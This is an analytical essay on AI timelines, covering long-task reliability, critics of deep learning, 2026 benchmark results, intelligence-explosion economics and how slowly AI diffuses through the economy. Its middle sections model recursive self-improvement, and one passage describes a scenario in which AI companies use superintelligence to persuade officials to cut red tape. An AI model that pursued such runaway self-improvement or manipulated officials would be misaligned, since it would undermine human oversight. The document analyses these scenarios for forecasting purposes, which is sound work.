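A long task gives a model many chances to fail. If it does each step correctly 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a task of 100 steps 37% of the time and one of 1,000 steps almost never. If it does each step correctly 99.9% of the time, it completes the 1,000-step task 37% of the time. An error rate that hardly matters in a short conversation can therefore make a system useless for a month's work.

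Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable on cases that differ from their training examples. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he proposed combining them with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. Sarma and colleagues place him among the most sceptical of those who expect AGI to need a new approach. He was still sceptical in September 2026, when, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, he disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

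Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Willison (2025) quotes his complaint about the "cognitive deficits" of the models he used while writing nanochat, a small program for building a chatbot. They kept misinterpreting his unusual code because they had memorized the usual ways of writing such programs. Marcus also worries about how models handle unfamiliar cases, though Karpathy expects a much shorter wait for AGI than the sceptics who would abandon deep learning.

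AI systems have since completed some very long tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), mentions an AI-assisted project that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. It also cites OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The calculation above is too pessimistic for such work because a model can correct mistakes it notices.

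But programmers can run tests on a program, and mathematicians can check a proof. An AI can make thousands of bad attempts at a proof without harm if it can recognise a good one. A company that lets an AI negotiate with its suppliers gets one attempt, and may not find out for months whether it went well. Success in mathematics and programming is therefore weaker evidence about reliability in the rest of the economy.

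### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to run AMI Labs. He thinks a system needs a "world model", an internal representation it can use to predict what will happen and plan. His proposed design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. For example, a system can predict that a falling glass will break without predicting the position of every piece.

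Part of LeCun's argument is about data. Kiến Thức's *bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports his estimate that a typical large model trains on 20 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in around two megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 100 terabytes in total. The child has therefore taken in at least as much data as the model, directly from the world.

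This conflicts with Patel's argument, because if visual data makes children intelligent, they don't learn from unusually little data, and most of the millionfold gap disappears. Patel replies that people who are born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else. If that is right, the 100 terabytes can't be essential, which weakens LeCun's case. Both men could still be right that today's methods lack something.

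*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026. In September, he told an audience in Paris that they aren't a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His alternative, world models, is well funded but unproven. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), AMI Labs has $1.03 billion, but papers from his own circle in May showed that current world models are still brittle.

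A weak grasp of the physical world would delay robots, but it might not delay AI that does research on a computer. Such AI could then help develop better world models. LeCun's criticism therefore supports a long timeline only if language models can't do much of that research.

### How quickly did earlier barriers fall?

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves, so the test measures something close to learning from few examples. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

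The foundation also tested Astra with a second harness, the software that passes the game to the model and handles its responses, and Astra scored 99.9%. The foundation uses the 62.7% for comparisons because the standard harness is the same for every company's model. The second harness used features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. Better context management therefore accounted for much of what the model seemed to lack, at least in short games. It is less clear whether the same approach would succeed in six months of office work.

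FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports. Epoch AI had corrected the set between the two scores and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

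Since then, AI has moved on from test problems to open ones. OpenAI's system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. That fairly describes what AI has yet to show, but a sceptic in 2024 would probably have named much easier tasks as beyond AI.

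None of these results tests whether a model improves over months in one job, whether it can learn from a handful of real attempts when it can't make more, or whether it can work in a stranger's kitchen. Larger video games would be a useful intermediate test, because they take many hours and a new one requires new skills. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) names quick mastery of an unfamiliar game as one of the main remaining differences between people and AI.

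Ege Erdil expects that difference to disappear soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Even so, his median estimate for full automation is 2040.

### Could AI find what is missing?

Sarma and colleagues describe a strong version of the missing-method argument, in which today's AI falls short of AGI and also can't invent the methods needed to reach it. Patel held a similar view in December 2025. He found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century.

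Eleven months later he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He still thinks AI is worse than people at almost everything, and notes that it can't edit his videos. But he now believes that it can become very good at AI research without first catching up with people at other tasks, and that the research will then close those gaps.

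He reasons from mathematics, where AI has succeeded through persistence and by connecting ideas from different areas. He thinks these strengths are worth more in AI research, because an AI company needs a method that works but can do without a theory of why it works. As an example, he cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2015, two years before they did.

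Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, disagrees. He expects models to become superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years, which will make experiments much easier to run, but he doesn't expect this to produce models that are very different in kind. The disagreement is about whether finding a new method mostly requires many experiments or a kind of insight that AI hasn't shown. The transformer example supports Patel's view, although it is easier to see how existing ideas fit together once somebody has combined them.

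### From "something is missing" to a date

Believing that something essential is missing doesn't imply a particular date. Sarma and colleagues associate the milder version, in which deep learning needs some specific improvements, with AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and the version in which deep learning needs replacing with the 2050s or later. LeCun himself said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", but that it could take much longer.

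A simple model can turn assumptions about missing ideas into dates. Suppose each missing idea takes five years to find on average, and the chance of finding it in the next year doesn't depend on how long people have already looked. The chance that a given idea is still missing after ten years is then *e*^(−10/5), or about 14%.

Suppose two ideas are missing and researchers can't start on the second until they have found the first. The chance that they find neither in ten years is 14%, and the chance that they find only one is 27%, so the chance that at least one idea is still missing is 41%. With three missing ideas, we add the 27% chance of finding exactly two, for a total of 68%. The table also shows what happens if researchers look for all the ideas at once, or if AI triples the rate at which they find them.

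| Missing ideas | Still waiting after ten years, one idea after another | All ideas at once | One after another, at triple the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 41% | 25% | 2% |
| 3 | 68% | 35% | 6% |

Nobody knows which row applies. One idea might close all four gaps above, since Patel thinks a system that learned as people do would largely solve robotics too. But he admits that researchers have repeatedly solved what they thought was the last obstacle and then discovered another.

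The average of five years is also a guess. Deep learning took off in 2012, the transformer followed in 2017, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, so the intervals were five and seven years. Someone with a different list of breakthroughs would get a different average. If each idea takes ten years on average, the chance that at least one of the two is still missing rises from 41% to 74%. If each takes two and a half years, it falls to 9%.

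Progress may come from many small changes rather than a few big ideas. Genewein and colleagues note that algorithms have become more efficient largely in this way. If the ten years of expected work consist of twenty small steps instead of two large ones, the chance of still waiting after ten years is 47%, close to the 41% for two large steps. After fifteen years, the chance is only 2%, compared with 20% for two large steps. A very long wait is therefore much more likely if progress depends on a couple of breakthroughs.

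The model also leaves out the time companies need to turn a discovery into a product. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Patel expects AI's ability to learn on the job to improve gradually in the same way after a first partial success.

The rate of discovery matters most. We can't tell from the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic whether anyone is finding fundamentally new ideas faster. New ideas may also be getting harder to find, as the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude in work that Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises. A forecaster who thinks that two ideas are missing, and that AI is equally likely to triple the rate of discovery or leave it unchanged, should put the chance that at least one is still missing after ten years at 21%. Almost all of that 21% comes from the case in which AI leaves the rate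 unchanged.

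## What if AI that does AI research speeds progress up only a little?

Most short timelines depend on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If the loop is strong, a software-only intelligence explosion could happen despite limits on money and chips, and automated researchers could quickly find a missing method. If it is weak, those obstacles could delay transformative AI by about as much as the earlier calculations suggest.

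### When does the loop sustain itself?

The loop begins when AI systems take over part of AI research. Their extra labour produces better algorithms, which let the company run more copies of its AI on the same chips and train a more capable successor. The larger, better workforce then looks for further improvements.

A machine able to design better machines would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. In farming, computer hardware and drug development, steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI self-improvement sustains itself only if each round of better software adds enough research labour to more than offset the greater difficulty of the next round.

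Economists describe this balance with *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, which doubles the AI workforce. If *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research and therefore another six months. If *r* is 0.8, the next three doublings take 7.1, 8.5 and 10.1 months, so progress slows. If *r* is 1.2, they take 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months, so progress accelerates.

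*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, about 1.2 and 1.3 from computer vision, and 1.9 from language models. The language-model estimate comes from Ho and Whitfill, who also warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton helped write *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* In it, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that an *r* of 1.2 to 1.9 would make progress ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation, if nothing else got in the way. With an *r* of 1.9, the six-month example gives a similar result, since a tenfold acceleration takes 19 months and a 130-fold gain in efficiency. But with an *r* of 1.2, it takes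 about four years and a millionfold gain, and nobody knows whether algorithms can improve that much. Genewein and colleagues note that such growth normally flattens into an S-shaped curve, and that it is unknown when this would happen for AI research.

Full automation could also cause a large one-time jump in progress, even if *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can match top researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. The leading companies employ thousands. After the jump, progress would gradually slow down.

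Treating the workforce as a single number is a problem because it implies that enough first-year students could do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, instead treats research as a collection of tasks that all have to get done. AI must then both become cheaper to run and learn to do more tasks. If it only becomes cheaper, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. If it only learns to do more tasks, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more work.

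Tadepalli estimates the growth in what AI can do from METR's time horizons. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the required 1, while the return on efficiency is only 1.07. When he varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He says this isn't the probability of an explosion, and that the largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Some of the simulated explosions would also be slow. By the arithmetic above, with a return of 1.07, progress becomes ten times faster only after a gain of 15 orders of magnitude. He leaves out the most common objection to the loop, that research also takes computing power for experiments.

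### Experiments need computing power as well as thought

An AI company that suddenly had a million excellent researchers would still have only so many chips on which to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on how easily careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. In Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the standard formula for effective research effort, *F*, is

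*F* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *K* is computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour from people or AI, γ is the weight on computing power, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).

Suppose *K* and *L* both equal 1 today and have equal weight. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and *F* = 1/(0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*). As research labour grows without limit, 0.5/*L* vanishes and research effort, *F*, approaches 2, only double today's level. For any σ below 1, the ceiling on *F* is 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

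| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 4 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 1.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 2.3 | 35 | 330 | No limit |

Progress speeds up by at most these multiples, and by less if researchers duplicate one another's work. The elasticity matters little when AI multiplies research labour by four but a great deal when it multiplies labour by a thousand, so we can't learn much about the ceiling from modest speedups.

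Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two replace each other easily, companies should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee. The 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, give an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computing power.

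The second version changes one assumption. A useful experiment now has to be close in size to the company's largest models, so experiments need more computing power as those models grow. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

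We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The assumed ratio would do no harm if it were wrong by the same factor every year, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly off.

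Tadepalli uses a central elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. He takes the central value from an Epoch AI model of automation, so it isn't an independent measurement of how AI companies do research.

The size of useful experiments also determines whether better algorithms can relieve the shortage. If an algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Experiments then grow along with labour, which removes the ceiling. But if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the company's largest training runs, the number of tests depends on how many such runs fit on the research chips, and better algorithms don't change that. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at larger scales, though researchers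 can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

Even an elasticity of 1 might not be enough for an explosion. Research speed would then have no ceiling, but Whitfill and Wu's conditions imply that *r* must exceed 2 if computing power and labour have equal weight, because computing power isn't growing. None of the central estimates above reaches 2. This threshold applies only if better algorithms don't reduce the computing power that experiments need.

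Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the compute limit would matter late. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, he considers a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to the elasticity of 0.83 and allows a speed-up of about 30-fold. With a ceiling that high, years of progress could happen in a few months. Davidson and Houlden put about 60% probability on a software explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% on it compressing more than ten. These estimates apply after AI has fully automated AI research, and they assume that the computing power for experiments stays fixed.

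The table supports Davidson less than the ceiling alone suggests. At an elasticity of 0.83, a company needs 1,000 times its present research labour to make research ten times faster. Millions of automated researchers would supply that much labour, but a company whose AI still needed people for a tenth of the work might fall far short.

### Erdil's case against a software explosion

Erdil argued in 2025 that a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as other remote work, because it involves much more than writing code and reasoning about experimental results. People who focus on those two activities overlook the messy details of a real workplace. If Erdil is right, AI won't automate AI research much earlier than most other office jobs, and the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research will start too late to make timelines short.

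Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect the opposite order. AI research happens almost entirely on computers and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else's, keep detailed records of it, and have a strong commercial reason to automate it. I find the argument about incentives and data more convincing than the one about clear measures, because choosing what to research is the hardest part to score.

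Erdil's second argument is that many algorithmic improvements work only at large scale. Researchers would then need a lot of computing power both to discover these improvements and to benefit from them. People often assume instead that better software reduces the computing power every model needs by the same factor.

There is some evidence that the gains from better algorithms depend on training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which pre-training algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales. The paper illustrates an extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, improving *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving *A* from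 100 to 1,000 doesn't raise capability until the company gets more chips.

The same paper offers another explanation for the pattern. Companies expected to have more computing power every year, so they looked for algorithms that would work with it. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for improvements at a fixed scale, but we don't know how many they would find.

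Erdil gave a roughly 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months within the next decade, while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He admitted that his arguments weren't very strong, and said that if they were wrong, a software explosion would be about as likely as not. His scepticism about the feedback loop is compatible with explosive growth later, after AI has automated much of the economy and made far more chips and data available.

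### Each round takes time

Improving an algorithm doesn't immediately produce a better AI researcher, because the company first has to train a new model. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the generation time. He shows that capability can't rise towards infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Many economic models leave this out because they assume improvements feed back continuously.

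Long training runs can take three months or more. If every round of training took three months and doubled efficiency, two years would bring a 256-fold gain. Training time this long rules out a leap within days, but an explosion could still happen fast enough to surprise most governments. Companies might shorten the rounds by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added training time to their model of AI takeoff, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its results.

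A loop can also speed up only part of the research. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, the total would fall only by half, and no further savings would be possible. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI progress could accelerate on narrow tasks, such as optimising code, but be much slower on work that is harder to check. Transformative AI could then remain distant even though AI research had become much faster.

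### How much did AI speed up AI research in 2026?

Anthropic uses an index to measure how much of its AI research and development its own systems do. Chan and colleagues report that the share these systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI systems also wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's researchers built the index by dividing the work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time it took and rating how far AI had automated it. They published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which categories account for the rise.

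If AI does 26% of the work instantly and people still have to do the other 74%, research goes at most 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate that AI development at Anthropic had become very roughly twice as fast is a more direct measure of the rate of progress than the share of work automated. If that estimate is right, much of the speedup must come from AI that assists people with the remaining work, or from further automation between August and November.

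Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate in an April survey, reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. Earlier in the year, METR's own study of programmers had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the staff are right, research as a whole would be 1.6 to 2.3 times faster, based on the first column of the table. METR's twofold estimate falls in the middle of that range, so it is compatible with every elasticity in the table.

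OpenAI's results are also uneven. Its latest models fail some debugging problems from its own research that experienced staff solve in hours or days. These failures support Erdil's view that research involves hard work that simple coding tests don't measure. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since the company is short of chips, this growth suggests the help has some value.

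AI's research judgement is improving too. Anthropic compared how well its models and human researchers chose the next step in a project. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But picking a good next step is easier than deciding which project to start.

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether all this creates a self-sustaining loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Making training 2.7 times more efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the two rise in proportion. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

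Claude's score rose by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. If Claude's help raised productivity fourfold over that period, as the staff survey suggests, each point added about 9% to productivity, or 4% if productivity only doubled. Both figures are below the threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop wasn't yet self-sustaining, though they think it was getting stronger.

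This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the survey figure. But OpenAI's rapid increase in AI coding suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. The average since early 2025 also hides a recent rise. In the surveys that Lifland and colleagues cite, Anthropic staff's estimate of their speed-up from AI rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If that was accurate, the loop passed the 15% threshold over those months unless Claude gained more than about eight points.

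The evidence therefore shows that AI already speeds up AI research by a useful amount, but not whether the speedup will grow by itself. I put more weight on METR's twofold estimate than on the staff surveys, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

### How small does the speed-up have to be?

Even a modest speed-up could turn a long timeline into a short one if it lasted. In the earlier example with a gap of ten orders of magnitude, where computing power stops growing after four years, transformative AI arrives in early 2042. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress from the start, that date moves up to mid-2034. A lasting speed-up of about 1.5 times is enough to move it to the end of 2036.

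But a speedup is hard to sustain. Algorithms improved threefold a year while companies were rapidly adding researchers and computing power for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that research staff alone grew about 2.3-fold a year. If spending stops growing, AI has to make up for the lost growth in researchers and computing power before it can speed up progress. If *r* is 1 and research effort used to triple every year, a one-time doubling of effort makes up for less than eight months of the lost growth.

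## Could capable AI take decades to transform the economy?

AI could become very capable within a few years and still take decades to change how most people work. Companies first have to build useful products with it, and then their customers have to reorganise their work around those products. A forecaster who believes this can expect AGI in 2030 and still have a long timeline for transformative AI.

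How long the delay lasts matters more than whether there is one. If AI took as long to spread as electricity did in American factories, two to four decades, AGI in 2030 would transform the economy between 2050 and 2070. If AI spread four times as fast, the transformation would come between 2035 and 2040.

Researchers may also expect a long lag. In the AI Impacts survey, the median date for full automation of labour was 69 years after the one for machines that can do every task. Sarma and colleagues note that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, so the gap could reflect slow diffusion. But the median for full automation had been 2164 in a survey one year earlier, and an estimate that shifts by 48 years in one year is a poor guide to how long diffusion will take.

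### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound. They call it "normal" because they expect it to affect society as other general-purpose technologies have, through a long series of steps that better AI can't skip.

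In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Disappointing models and breakthroughs therefore shouldn't change how sympathetic anyone is to their view, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 don't count against it.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from research to social change into four stages with different speed limits. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides of the same name for a World Bank conference.

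| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others |
| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | Developers can't safely rehearse many real situations |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People take time to learn new habits |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Organisations, laws and professional rules change slowly |

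The stages also depend on one another. *AI 2027* has a company develop superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think progress requires repeated exchange between research and everyday use, as Steve Newman explains in *Lab vs. Life*. Their main example is self-driving cars. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which led to better cars. But safety limited how far developers could expand driving in each round, so the process took more than two decades. DeepMind's AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess in hours because it could play against itself with no risk to anyone's safety.

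The essay treats high-stakes tasks separately, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) points out. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Organisations have some reason to be cautious. A sepsis detection tool from Epic, a medical software company, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

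### Why electricity took so long

For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics, according to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*. Many factory owners began by replacing their steam engine with one large electric motor. The motor still drove every machine through the same shafts and belts, so the work hardly changed.

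The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order a product needed them, but this required new buildings, new jobs and different management. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models, and that this has little to do with how fast the technology improves.

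AI can speed up one step of a job without making the whole job much faster. If AI drafts a contract in a minute but the client's lawyers still take three weeks to approve it, the deal closes only slightly sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a job that weren't bottlenecks, since earlier software had already made them efficient. The remaining bottlenecks are often legal or institutional. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

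In competitive fields, rivals' productivity gains may also cancel each other out. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, neither gains much advantage and the court has more to read.

Electricity is only one precedent, and it may exaggerate the delay. Electric motors couldn't advise owners on how to rearrange their factories, but AI could plan much of its own adoption, write the software that connects it to existing systems and train the staff. It couldn't make regulators or trade unions agree to the changes, however.

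### Who needs to adopt AI?

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may need years to approve a sepsis detector, but its doctors can already use ChatGPT without approval. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

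Narayanan and Kapoor answer that diffusion depends not only on access to AI but also on how much people use it and for what. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The two sides' figures differ sixfold, though they cover the same profession at about the same time. The surveys probably count different things, and neither figure measures how often AI changed a treatment.

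Measures of how intensively people use AI support Narayanan and Kapoor more clearly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users quickly but took about a year to gain the next 100 million.

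AI Futures Project's more important reply is that AI can matter before most of the economy adopts it. In its scenario, the crucial users are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies have few regulators, and if their automated research leads to superintelligence, they can use the superintelligence to overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

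This reply depends on AI research accelerating by itself, which is still uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor think even self-improving AI couldn't remove limits outside it, such as the time needed to test a drug or learn how people respond to an economic policy. But they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the world. AI Futures Project attributes the long development of self-driving cars to the amount of data the AI needed. An AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager could get through the product stage much faster, but it would still face the laws and habits that slow the last stage.

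AI's economic effects have been gradual so far, but *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a slow start doesn't mean AI will continue to behave like past technologies. That is correct, because an exponential process also starts slowly. Still, the slow start is evidence against the expectation that each new capability would transform the economy within months.

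Slow diffusion would delay mass unemployability the most of Ord's three thresholds, because millions of employers would have to change first. AI might need to transform only a few thousand laboratories and engineering firms to double the rate of technological progress, although their inventions would then have to pass through the same four stages.

### Adoption and output in 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with no change to the question. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in nearly five years.

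New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, so a straight-line projection may be too pessimistic. The Census question also gives a small shop the same weight as a bank with 100,000 employees. But a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts as an adopter, and most adopters are probably far from reorganising their work.

Larger firms are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures rely on managers' reports about their own companies. Because "any effect" includes very small ones, the survey would also miss a growing benefit at companies that had already reported one. But if agents quickly produced profits, more companies should have noticed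 by now.

Programming is a better test, because programmers adopted AI early and need few permits. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

A bottleneck outside coding could explain this result. Suppose coding originally took 36% of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and testing it, took as long as before. A release would then take 64% + 36%/2.8, or 77%, of the original time, so the team could make 30% more releases. Even if coding became instantaneous, the team could make only 56% more. The 2.8 figure is a high estimate of the speedup, because 180% is the top of the range and some of the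 extra activity may be code that nobody needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern. But AI agents are starting to test, review and plan software too, so the remaining 64% may shrink. The missing downloads are harder to fix, because people have limited time to try new programs, however many are released.

All of these figures are compatible with both views about the 2030s. AI Futures Project expects the large economic effects to come after AI has transformed research inside a few companies, so its forecast doesn't require most firms to be earning more from AI in 2026. The figures do make it hard to believe that AI is already spreading quickly through the broader economy.

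### When would Nvidia earn as much as remote workers?

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025) argues that no benchmark measures how close AI is to automating remote work, so forecasters often extrapolate a vague sense of how impressive AI is. He prefers to extrapolate revenue, especially Nvidia's, because the company publishes it every quarter and sells chips to most of the industry.

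Erdil first estimates the annual revenue that would correspond to full automation of remote work. Wages and other labour income make up about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages. That gives about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces around a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion worldwide. He lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have a smaller share of such jobs.

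In April 2025, extending Nvidia's growth put annual revenue of $20 trillion seven to eight years away. The starting point is now higher: Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. That is $463 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow 43-fold, or 5.4 doublings, to reach $20 trillion. If it kept growing at 103% a year, it would get there in 5.3 years, in early 2032.

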